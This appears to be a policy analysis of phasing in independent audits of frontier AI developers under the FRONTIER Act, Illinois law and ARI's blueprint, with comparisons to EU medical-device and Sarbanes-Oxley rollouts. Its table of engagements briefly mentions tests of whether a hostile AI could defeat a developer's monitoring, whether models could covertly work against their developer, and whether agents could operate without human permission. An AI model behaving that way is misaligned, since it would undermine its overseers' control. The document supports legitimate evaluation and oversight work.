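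Splitting the two tiers also lets some audits begin sooner. The June draft reserved both tiers for licensed IVOs, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, so no audit could have begun until the government had licensed one. The July text lets compliance audits start without waiting for licences, which is probably its biggest improvement to the staging.

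### When the IVO assessments begin

The FRONTIER Act ties the start of adequacy assessments to the licensing of the first available IVO. A very large developer must retain an IVO within one year of the day the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or within 90 days of first qualifying as very large, whichever is later. The Act requires licensing rules within 180 days of enactment but sets no deadline for the first licence.

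Once retained, the IVO works continuously and decides how often to report, but it must report at least every six months. After each report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the plan is good enough. The developer must send the Under Secretary a summary, including the IVO's opinion of the plan, within 30 days of receiving the report. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical incident.

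### A timeline from July 1, 2027

Suppose Congress passed the July text unchanged, the President signed it on July 1, 2027, and the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO on October 1, 2028, about nine months after the deadline for the licensing rules. These two dates are invented, but the other dates follow from the bill.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Transparency reports become compulsory. The emergency power and the limits on state law take effect. |
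| December 28, 2027 | Deadline for the rules on frameworks and IVO licences, and for the incident-reporting channel |
| January 1, 2028 | The Under Secretary's first yearly report on incidents is due |
| July 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published a framework, registered with the Under Secretary and retained a compliance auditor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, owes its first report on the IVO market. |
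| October 1, 2028 | The Under Secretary licenses the first IVO (assumed) |
| October 1, 2029 | Very large developers must have retained an IVO |
| April 1, 2030 | The first adequacy reports are due, if the IVOs start work on the last permitted day |
| May 1, 2030 | Developers owe the Under Secretary their responses and must publish redacted reports |

The first adequacy reports would arrive two years and nine months after the bill is signed. Compliance audits would start after one year, but the bill sets no date for finishing them. The GAO would write its first study of the IVO market before any IVO was licensed. The incident report is due four days after the deadline for opening the channel that collects incidents, because the drafters gave that report a calendar date but counted most of the other deadlines from enactment. Deadlines set in these two ways tend to fall too close together when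 a bill passes later than its drafters hoped.

The bill gives a company 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer to have a framework, a registration and an auditor in place. Each company's status is recalculated on the first day of every month, so one that first qualified on September 1, 2028 would have until November 30. Illinois allows the 90 days only for the audit.

The July 2027 row could cause the most trouble. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though a court might read "new" as exempting existing laws. If the office is right, the federal act would cancel the Illinois audit six months before it was due to start, and the federal audit would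 not become binding until six months after that start date. The country's first compulsory audits would therefore come later than if Congress had done nothing.

Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's rewrite would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Someone would still have to decide whether a state audit is "more protective" if it starts earlier than a federal audit but is otherwise similar. A simpler fix would displace each state duty only on the day its federal counterpart begins. ARI's test comes close to this, because complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only where a federal obligation covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well.

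### How deep the first audits should go

Two auditors can both report finding no problem and mean quite different things. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. A level does not grade the company, since an auditor could be very confident that a developer's safeguards are poor.

At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It tests several versions through an interface, can switch off the safety filters, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. It could conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. It takes the company's word for most other things. The team would not discover a riskier model running elsewhere in the company, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". They concede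 that some other industries would not call work this light an audit.

An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and relies mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own safety tests, reads its release checklists and decision records, interviews people in several departments and confirms that the model being audited is the one customers use. This evidence supports a conclusion such as "the company ran the tests it described and followed its release rule for this launch". The auditor still assumes that the unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones and that the company is not engaged in systematic deception.

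AAL-3 audits drop most of the sampling. The lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model, may look into anything and watches major decisions as the company makes them. By accounting for the company's use of computing power, the auditor could conclude that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The audit would uncover most concealment, but might still miss it if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment or had outside accomplices.

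AAL-4 is for a company or country that auditors expect to cheat. Its standard of proof comes from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check an agreement between the United States and China. Several unconnected teams work independently, hardware produces records that nobody can alter undetected, and inspectors arrive unannounced. These measures could show whether a developer had kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them, unless it used a method that the system's designers had never imagined.

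In January 2026 the authors considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of that year, given some investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious funding began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Their cost estimates are rougher than their dates: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. For a developer that only just qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act, a $1 million audit would cost about 6 percent of yearly revenue, but only 0.3 percent of what the developer spends on AI.

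A legislature staging audits by depth would start at a low assurance level and specify when the level rises. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they define leading companies as those that have built, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the state of the art.

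The compliance audits that legislators have written cannot simply start at AAL-1 in the first year and move to AAL-2 in the second. The auditor has to say whether the company follows its framework in practice, and an AAL-1 auditor cannot see gaps between documents and practice. A law that started at AAL-1 would have to set an easier question for the first year, such as whether one named model has the dangerous capabilities that its developer says it lacks. The FRONTIER Act names no level, but it entitles the compliance auditor to all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the job, which suggests AAL-2 from the start. It is unclear whether enough firms will be able to work at that level by mid-2028.

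### Who does the examining

ARI proposes starting with government examiners because, it argues, no healthy market of IVOs exists. In phase one of its blueprint, federal staff conduct every examination. One group tests the models, and another, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, examines the company's safety practices. In phase two, the government and one accredited IVO of the developer's choosing both examine each developer. In phase three, two IVOs conduct the examinations instead, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

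The phases advance separately for each type of risk. ARI lists five: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Work in each area shifts from federal staff to private firms only after a designated official certifies, against fixed criteria, that the area has enough accredited examiners. A developer could therefore have two private cyber examiners while federal staff still did all the work on manipulation. Separate timing suits the way expertise develops, since a firm that is good at attacking software may know nothing about influence campaigns. With a single national start date, private firms would take over both areas at once, even if examiners were ready in only one.

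ARI's plan hands only compliance work to IVOs. In every phase, the government still judges whether a framework is adequate, because ARI sees that judgment as part of writing the next set of standards. The government also keeps a share of the examinations in every area, even in phase three, so that its staff stay current and can repeat an IVO's work. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act gives the adequacy judgment to private IVOs and leaves the government to license them.

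Phase two looks like the most useful part of the design. Two examiners assess the same company for the same risk, and any marked difference between their findings triggers a review. After a few rounds, the regulator would know which IVOs miss things before relying on them. It would also learn something about how well its own staff examine companies. The drawback is that each developer must be examined twice for each type of risk.

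ARI would stage liability in the same way. An IVO could have limited protection from lawsuits while the government is examining the same risk, since nobody is relying on the IVO alone. It would lose that protection as private examinations take over. The FRONTIER Act would instead make licensed IVOs immune from the start for losses from a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade firms to enter an untested business, but making it permanent removes one of the stronger reasons to do the work carefully.

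Phase one is the weak point of the blueprint. ARI's plan has the government examine every covered developer from the outset, with no provision for delaying this until it has hired staff. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit and keep enough specialists. ARI answers that the government can maintain deep expertise but probably can't handle the volume of work that continuous examination requires, and it asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers. If Congress withheld the money, the phase one examinations would be required but not carried out, and there would be no private examiners to do them instead.

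### Approval at the end of the path, or at the beginning

Requiring a company to obtain approval before release demands more of the examiner than any other duty. An auditor who is unsure can write a qualified report, but an approving official has to decide yes or no while the company holds back a finished product. The earlier duties produce the information that official needs. Published frameworks show which results the company itself regards as dangerous, incident reports show which safeguards fail in practice, and compliance audits show whether the company's test records can be trusted. Several rounds of adequacy assessments would give the official precedents for how much protection is enough. The FRONTIER Act does not require approval, but a legislature could add it after those rounds, perhaps first for the riskiest models of the largest developers.

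Representative Pramila Jayapal would put approval first. Under her National AI Charter Act, an outline not yet introduced as a bill, every AI company would need a charter to operate, and Congress would approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the outline does not define "AI company". Starting with approval would prevent high-risk systems from reaching the public unexamined while the scheme is being built, but the testing facilities, criteria and staff would all have to exist on the first day. If they did not, the government would either delay every release or approve models on too little evidence.

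The United States may already have something like approval without criteria. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified grounds. ARI is an advocacy group arguing for a statute, so its description should be read with some caution. If it is accurate, the country has reached the last step of the path without taking most of the earlier ones, and a staged law would partly serve to set rules for a power that officials already use.

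ARI's own proposal falls between the two. Each framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they settled it. Reviewers would have much less to do because only contested models would wait, but someone would have to notice the problem and raise the dispute.

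### Fixed dates and capacity triggers

A company can plan for a fixed date and cannot easily postpone it. Examiners can plan too, because they know when customers will need them. The drawback is that companies may be required to have an audit before anyone is competent to perform it.

A capacity trigger avoids that but may never be met. Before licensing an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must find every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses pass the bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. Nobody yet knows how to measure that risk, so a conscientious official could decide that no applicant qualifies. An official who disliked the scheme could also block it by delaying decisions. Congress would learn of the delay from the yearly GAO reports, but the bill doesn't require any action in response. Potential IVOs also have to spend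 money on staff and methods before any developer is obliged to hire them.

The trigger can also go off too early, because a single IVO with room for one client is enough to set it off. If five developers were very large by then, all five would have to retain an IVO within the year, even if the only licensed one could serve just one of them. The year's delay is meant to give other firms time to apply for licences, knowing that five customers were coming. If none did, four developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO when none was available to them. Once set off, the trigger works like a fixed date and has the same drawback.

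A better trigger would be the number of developers the licensed IVOs can audit, rather than the number of IVOs. The duty could begin when the IVOs together can audit every covered developer, or it could reach developers one at a time as capacity opens, starting with the largest. ARI's criteria would have to do something similar, but the blueprint does not specify them.

Who examines the companies until a trigger is met matters more. If ARI's trigger is never met, government staff continue the examinations, and ARI acknowledges that a robust IVO market may not emerge. Under the FRONTIER Act, compliance audits would continue without the trigger, but no outsider would have to judge whether the frameworks are adequate. Congress could close that gap with a backstop date. If the Under Secretary had licensed no IVO within, say, two years of enactment, CAISI would have to assess adequacy itself until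 one was ready. CAISI would need funding for this from the beginning, and a legislature that chose a trigger to save money may not want to provide it.

Triggers also have to be met well before the law expires. ARI's scheme ends nine years after enactment unless Congress renews it. If there weren't enough cyber examiners until year seven, phase three would have barely begun when legislators had to decide whether it worked.

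### Models released before the start date

The FRONTIER Act's treatment of models already in use depends on the duty. A transparency report covers only a new or substantially modified model, so a model released before enactment needs none. A framework, however, must apply to all of the developer's frontier models, including old ones. The compliance auditor checks the framework, so the audit covers the old models too. By contrast, the European Union's grace period for older models covers all of the duties on their providers.

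There is a fair case for exempting old models from duties tied to a release, because a developer cannot test a model before a launch that has already happened and may not have kept records that no law required at the time. These reasons do not justify exempting old models from continuing duties, because people can still misuse or steal them. A blanket exemption would also give developers a reason to rush models out in the last weeks before the start date, with less testing.

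An exemption can also be hard to keep track of, because developers keep changing models after release. Under the FRONTIER Act, an old model needs a transparency report once its developer makes a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Substantial modifications include letting customers fine-tune the model and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the criteria. Strict criteria would bring in most old models within months, since developers often add features, while loose ones would let a company keep rebuilding an exempt model for years.

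Later training also counts towards the compute threshold. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train is not a frontier model under the bill, but it becomes one if its developer uses another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. This applies whatever the model's original release date. A developer near the threshold would need to keep a running count for each model, and the auditor would need to see it.

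The exemption matters less when the auditor examines the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this because a developer runs many models at once, including research versions and copies made for particular customers, and an auditor may learn little about the rest from a clean result for the newest one. The auditor would instead ask how the company controls access to all of its models and who can change their safeguards, and the answers would depend little on when any one model was released.

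## What happens when an audit duty begins before there are enough auditors?

A developer that cannot find a competent auditor by the legal start date can break the law or hire an incompetent one. Hiring an incompetent auditor is more likely, since a weak report attracts less attention than a missing one. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking auditors to do the impossible encourages them to cut corners. Governments can postpone the duty, as the European Union did for medical devices and the United States did for the accounts of small companies.

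The first Illinois audits are about a year away. When the bill passed, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the 2028 start date left roughly a year and a half to build expertise. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* disagrees, arguing that the delay is long enough, that the audit is modest because it checks a company only against its own framework, and that the mandate will itself bring auditors into the field.

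### How many people can do this work

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a few hundred people worldwide were working full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by models, had about 15 to 20 people. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had far fewer resources than UK AISI.

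METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, is probably the best-known private evaluator. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it in April 2026 as a 30-person organization. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that it had about 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent, not money. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more positive about recruitment, citing strong interest from candidates and several good hires. These accounts can both be true if METR is hiring well but its workload is growing faster than its staff.

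Recent engagements give a better idea of capacity than headcounts do.

| Engagement | People | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Whether someone acting as a hostile AI could defeat the company's monitoring |
| METR at Anthropic, announced by October 2026 | 6 | Not stated | Risks across the company, with employee-level access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer |
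| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Not stated | 6 weeks | The quality and coverage of alignment tests |

The first row comes from METR's list of its own reviews, and the second from Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The blogger thezvi describes the two OpenAI agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

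Apollo's team will spend two person-years at one company. If six developers, the number that signed the White House accord, each needed an audit of that size every year, the work would occupy 12 specialists full-time. Even if each audit took three times as much work, 36 specialists could do them all. The field has that many people, though most of them already have other work.

Other schemes would need many more auditors. In the second phase of ARI's blueprint, the government and a private organization would both examine every developer for each of five types of risk. With six developers and six people on each team, that comes to 360 examiners, which could be more people than work in the entire field. The team size is a guess, and the total would be lower if one team covered several risks. Even so, a date that is feasible for compliance audits may be far too early for continuous examination.

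Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that even six people are enough to audit one company. He told Global Security Mag that a team of that size would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would miss any problems in the areas it never reached. Krell sells security services, so he has an interest in larger audits, but his point applies to any small team with broad access. An auditor can deal with this problem by narrowing the question and stating clearly what it did not examine.

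### The wrong mix of skills

Most of these specialists have never performed a compliance audit. They know how to make a model reveal a dangerous capability, but an Illinois auditor will mostly check who approved a release and whether the company followed its own procedure. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Similarly, thezvi complains that none of OpenAI's November agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

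The large accounting firms employ hundreds of thousands of people and test internal controls every day, but few of their staff could judge whether a company had properly tested a model for biological-weapons risks. A news article, *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, as saying that many people expect developers to use the Big Four. He thought developers might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organizations including METR and Transluce.

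The obvious answer is for accounting firms and technical specialists to work together. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one lead auditor take responsibility for the whole report and subcontract the technical parts. An accounting firm could then supply most of the labour for an Illinois audit and use a handful of specialists for the tests. The main risk is that each firm may assume the other has checked something that falls between their tasks, such as whether the version that passed a test is the version that customers use.

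Not every specialist would accept the work. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. Under the Illinois law, the developer pays the auditor, so to do these audits METR would have to change its policy, work for free, or find someone else to pay.

The shortage of researchers who can test frontier models weakens the argument that a mandate will create its own supply of auditors. Audit fees should quickly attract accounting firms, which already know the audit business. The fees will do less to produce researchers with the necessary skills, whom METR has struggled to find even when it had the money to hire them. Brundage and colleagues consider the pool of talent in academia too large to ignore. They propose extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who could then earn additional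 income from audit work. That could increase the number of auditors within a year or two, although academics who audit part-time may later want jobs at the companies they audited.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must obtain independent outside evaluations, but only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. This exception spares companies a requirement they can't meet, but it also gives them a reason not to look very hard. A similar clause in an audit law should therefore require proof of the search, such as a list of the firms the company approached and their reasons for declining.

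### Missing standards and secure places to work

Audits would still be inconsistent even with more auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk in the United States is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. The institute is now updating it.

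An international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in 2026 (UK AISI, 2026). But UK AISI's account of the network's discussions lists basic questions that remained open, such as which measurements evaluators should prioritise and how flexible a report template should be. The AI Evaluator Forum's own standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work and limits on publication. It can help a reader understand how an evaluator reached a result, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

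A compliance auditor can take many of the criteria from the developer's own framework, but still needs to know how large a sample to examine and how serious a deviation must be to put the developer out of substantial compliance.

The third shortage is of security-cleared facilities, the rooms and computer systems where people with government clearances can handle classified or otherwise dangerous information. This shortage is the hardest to measure because evaluators tend to publish their staff numbers but not their clearances or secure workspace. Brundage and colleagues note that in fields such as biosecurity, even the test questions and answers may be too sensitive to publish. A private firm can hire a biologist in a few months, but the biologist may then wait much longer for a clearance, and the firm also needs a secure place to do the work.

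Cryptography may reduce this need, because it lets an evaluator run secret questions on a developer's model without revealing them to the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff as saying that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts in such a test. They think this guarantee will matter most for cybersecurity and government evaluations. Such tests don't help an auditor who needs to interview staff about a weapons test or read a classified threat assessment. Brundage and colleagues say that related methods, which so far have worked with small language models, must become much more efficient before they are practical for frontier models.

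The shortage of facilities is probably manageable for a first round of compliance audits. Most of the evidence is commercially confidential, not classified, and the auditor can read it at the developer's offices. The shortage matters much more for technical tests involving weapons, so requiring both from the same date would make little sense.

### Europe's medical device backlog

The European Union adopted its Medical Device Regulation in April 2017, after scandals involving faulty breast implants and other products. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices already needed certificates from "notified bodies", mostly private organizations that national authorities designate to examine products. The Regulation required manufacturers to obtain new certificates under stricter rules, even for devices that had been on sale for years. The notified bodies also had to qualify again.

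The new rules were due to apply in May 2020, but the EU postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. Most old certificates could remain valid until May 2024 at the latest, seven years after the rules were adopted. But manufacturers could not get new certificates until authorities had redesignated the examiners, known as notified bodies, and the first of these qualified only in January 2019.

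By January 2023, when the European Commission proposed more time, 36 notified bodies had qualified. The Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. At that rate, they would have issued only about 7,000 by May 2024, while about 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of that year. The gap was too large to close in time, even though one new certificate does not always replace exactly one old one.

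The EU passed the extension in March 2023, giving the highest-risk devices until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 26, 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 26. This condition was the best part of the extension because many manufacturers had applied late or sent incomplete files, and it gave extra time only to those that took the steps within their control. An AI law could similarly extend an audit deadline for a developer that had signed a contract and handed over its records, and refuse an extension to one that had waited until the last month.

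The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Europe had thousands of manufacturers making a vast range of products, while an AI audit law might cover six companies. A manufacturer without a certificate had to stop selling its device, so hospitals faced shortages and politicians had to act. An Illinois developer without an audit faces a penalty but can keep its models on the market, which puts less pressure on the state to extend the deadline.

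The old medical devices that stayed in use under extended certificates had also passed an earlier examination, however imperfect. A similar extension for AI would often leave a company with no compulsory outside examination, so the public would bear more of the risk of delay.

### Section 404 and small companies

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is closer to a compliance audit. Congress passed the Act in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's management to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as limits on who can approve payments or change the accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls.

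The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced the duties by company size. Companies with at least $75 million in publicly held shares had to comply for financial years ending on or after November 15, 2004. Smaller companies were supposed to follow, but the SEC postponed their auditor requirement six times.

| Date of decision | Auditor's opinion due from small companies for years ending on or after |
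|---|---|
| June 2003 (original rule) | April 15, 2005 |
| February 2004 | July 15, 2005 |
| March 2005 | July 15, 2006 |
| September 2005 | July 15, 2007 |
| December 2006 | December 15, 2008 |
| June 2008 | December 15, 2009 |
| October 2009 | June 15, 2010 |
| July 2010 | Never: Congress exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act |

Small companies had to start publishing management's own assessment for years ending on or after December 15, 2007, but the outside check never became mandatory for them.

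The shortage of standards contributed to the early trouble. The SEC approved the first auditing standard for internal controls in June 2004, five months before the requirement took effect for larger companies. Auditors and companies complained that it led to too much testing of trivial controls, and in 2007 regulators replaced it with a shorter standard that focused on the main risks. An SEC survey published in 2009 found that the average yearly cost for companies subject to the auditor requirement fell from $2.87 million before the 2007 changes to $2.33 million afterwards. Lessons from the first round made the requirement cheaper to meet, but by then small companies had already developed their arguments against being included.

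Small companies had reason to complain about the cost. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the median listed company worth $75 million or less paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. These figures covered the whole audit, not just internal controls, but much of the work is the same whatever the company's size.

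Later studies found that exemption had drawbacks too. The GAO reported in 2013 that exempt companies generally had to correct their published accounts more often than companies subject to the auditor requirement. Exempt companies are smaller and often have weaker accounting departments, so the difference does not prove that the exemption caused the errors. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that the exemption saved companies about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, while failure to fix unreported weaknesses lowered companies' earnings by about $719 million. The earnings estimate is uncertain because it depends on working out which companies had weaknesses they did not report.

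*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies near the $75 million size threshold tried to stay below it, for example by investing less or paying out more cash to shareholders. A laboratory near an AI threshold might similarly delay a training run or move spending into another year.

Section 404 is an imperfect comparison here too, because it relied on an established profession and a framework for internal controls that companies had known since 1992. Its main economic problem was that the cost fell heavily on small companies, but even the smallest developer covered in Illinois has more than $500 million in revenue. The harm from weak controls at a small listed company falls mostly on its own investors, whereas a small AI laboratory with weak safeguards could hurt people who have never dealt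 with it. Size is therefore a much poorer reason to exempt an AI developer permanently.

The political lesson applies better to AI audits. Each short postponement of section 404(b) seemed reasonable by itself, but together they gave opponents more than five years to win a permanent exemption. A legislature could let an agency postpone AI audits only once, for a fixed period, and only after the agency publishes evidence that auditors are unavailable. Any longer delay would need a new vote.

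### Government examiners first

ARI would start with federal staff rather than wait for private auditors. Government examiners can obtain clearances and use existing secure facilities, which would help most with weapons tests. But government would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists. METR's advertised salaries are far above ordinary federal pay, and any staff that a federal agency did hire from METR would reduce METR's own team.

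In response, ARI proposes housing the examiners somewhere with special hiring and pay powers, such as a national laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a sizeable technical team if it funds one. However, that team tests models and does research, so it does not prove that a government can also continuously examine every company's internal records.

This remedy suits a federal law better than the Illinois one. A state emergency agency would struggle to build a national laboratory's expertise for six audits a year. It could more realistically hire a few experts to read the reports and question the private auditors, which would also help the state decide whose work to trust.

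### Provisional licences

A provisional licence would let an audit firm begin auditing before it meets every requirement for a full licence. It might last 18 months and cover only compliance audits, or only one type of risk. After Sarbanes-Oxley, the American accounting regulator similarly required audit firms to register by October 2003, then inspected the quality of their work over the following years. Europe's device regulators instead made examiners qualify fully before they could issue new certificates, which protected quality but slowed the supply.

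California could have the same problem as Europe. Transparency Coalition reports that the state's registry law prohibits unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits. If registration opens late or moves slowly, the law will reduce the number of available auditors when Illinois needs them. Virginia has time to avoid this because its legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system and may consider a bill in early 2027.

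An auditor with a provisional licence may be a bad one, and the public may not notice the word "provisional" on a clean report. If a firm with several clients has still not met the full standard when its licence expires, refusing to renew it would leave those clients without an auditor, so the regulator will be tempted to give the firm another year.

Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with separate endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity, and limited roles for people without accreditation. A provisionally accredited firm could then work under a fully accredited lead auditor. If no firm has full accreditation yet, the regulator could repeat part of each provisional firm's work on the same evidence. Renewals should also be staggered so that losing one bad firm does not leave every developer without an auditor.

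### Trial audits without penalties

In a trial audit, an outside firm would do the full work and send its findings to the state, but the state would not penalise the developer for any problems found. Officials could learn things from a few trials that they could not learn by writing more guidance. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A state could do this by giving two firms the same developer's records and comparing their reports. Officials would learn from any disagreement which parts of the standard to rewrite.

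METR has shown that one organization can examine several companies in a single exercise. In early 2026, it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using non-public information from each company. It asked whether AI agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission, a narrower question than whether the companies followed all their safety rules. Still, the exercise suggests that a trial covering most of the leading developers is practical.

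If developers are exempt from penalties during a trial, one could admit to a serious failure and suffer no consequences. Depending on how legislators wrote the exemption, it could also escape penalties for old violations by confessing to them during the trial. The exemption should therefore cover only problems that the developer discloses fully and fixes by a deadline. Penalties for false statements, unreported incidents and concealment should still apply. ARI's proposal for reports on automated AI research includes a similar rule, which would protect developers that find and correct their own errors in good faith but punish those that knowingly make false statements.

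Companies might also prepare unusually well for a closely watched trial, or barely prepare because nothing is at stake. Either would make the results a poor guide to ordinary audits. The trial would still show where records are missing and how long the work takes, if the auditor chooses which releases to sample and the developer doesn't know the selection in advance.

### Accepting an audit done for another law

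If Illinois, California and New York each required separate annual audits of the same six developers, auditors would have to complete 18 audits a year. If the states accepted one another's reports, auditors would have to complete only six. That reduction is plausible because the state laws are already similar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard in practice.

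Developers could choose the easiest audit and use it in every state. One auditor's mistake would then affect every state that accepted the audit. The report would also cover only what the first state's law required. The Illinois audit does not clearly cover incident reporting, so a state that required auditors to check incident reports could not safely accept it as a complete substitute.

A state can accept part of a report and require a short additional audit for the rest, which would be much less work than a second complete audit. ARI's test for federal and state duties would also work here. The first audit must cover the same conduct as the second and protect the public at least as well. Regulators should also be able to read the full report and question the auditor, since they cannot judge from a public summary whether two audits are equivalent.

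### Limited liability for the first auditors

A developer may sue its auditor over an unfavorable report that damages its sales or share price, and the victims of a disaster may sue over a favorable report if the auditor missed the danger. Brundage and colleagues point out that most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so one claim could exceed many years of fees. Auditors may sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need auditing.

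Protecting auditors from both kinds of lawsuit would attract more firms, but it would also protect careless ones. ARI would phase out the protection, arguing that nothing could be worse for frontier AI safety than a large verification industry with immunity for its own negligence.

Lawsuits by developers and lawsuits by victims call for different rules. An auditor that reports an unwelcome finding in good faith, using accepted methods, should have lasting protection from a lawsuit by the developer, because it will still need to report such findings in year ten. Protection against victims' claims is harder to justify. A legislature could cap those claims for the first few years, but only for auditors that followed the available standards and disclosed what they had not checked.

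If auditors' liability is capped, some victims might recover less from the auditor than they lost. Brundage and colleagues therefore insist that protection for auditors must not create a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. ARI's blueprint would close that gap by giving developers no immunity or favorable legal presumption for passing an examination. Victims could still sue the developer, which usually has much more money than its auditor.

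## How are the terms of access to a developer's premises, models and records settled?

So far, developers and examiners have usually negotiated access in private, and the developer could withdraw if it disliked the terms. A mandatory audit removes that option, but a developer can still spend months arguing about which files, rooms and people the auditor may see. Nuclear and chemical inspectors faced this problem decades ago, and their treaties let them start before the two sides have agreed on every detail.

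### What examiners need and what developers fear

The access an examiner needs depends on what is being examined. For a technical test, Brundage and colleagues want at least generous access through a programming interface, plus a version of the model without guardrails if the aim is to find the worst it could do. An auditor checking release decisions mostly needs records and interviews, and may hardly use the model.

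| What the examiner may need | What it helps to check | What the developer fears losing |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the offices | How staff make safety decisions | Secrecy about unrelated products and plans |
| Visits to data centres | Whether computing power went where the company says it did | Physical security, and the privacy of others who use the site |
| The model, with and without safeguards | What it could do in the wrong hands | The weights, or an unguarded version that would help criminals |
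| Training records | Which behaviour the training rewarded | Methods that a rival could copy |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedures | Control over what employees disclose, including legal advice |
| Internal logs and incident reports | Problems that the company missed or left out | Customer data, and evidence for a lawsuit |

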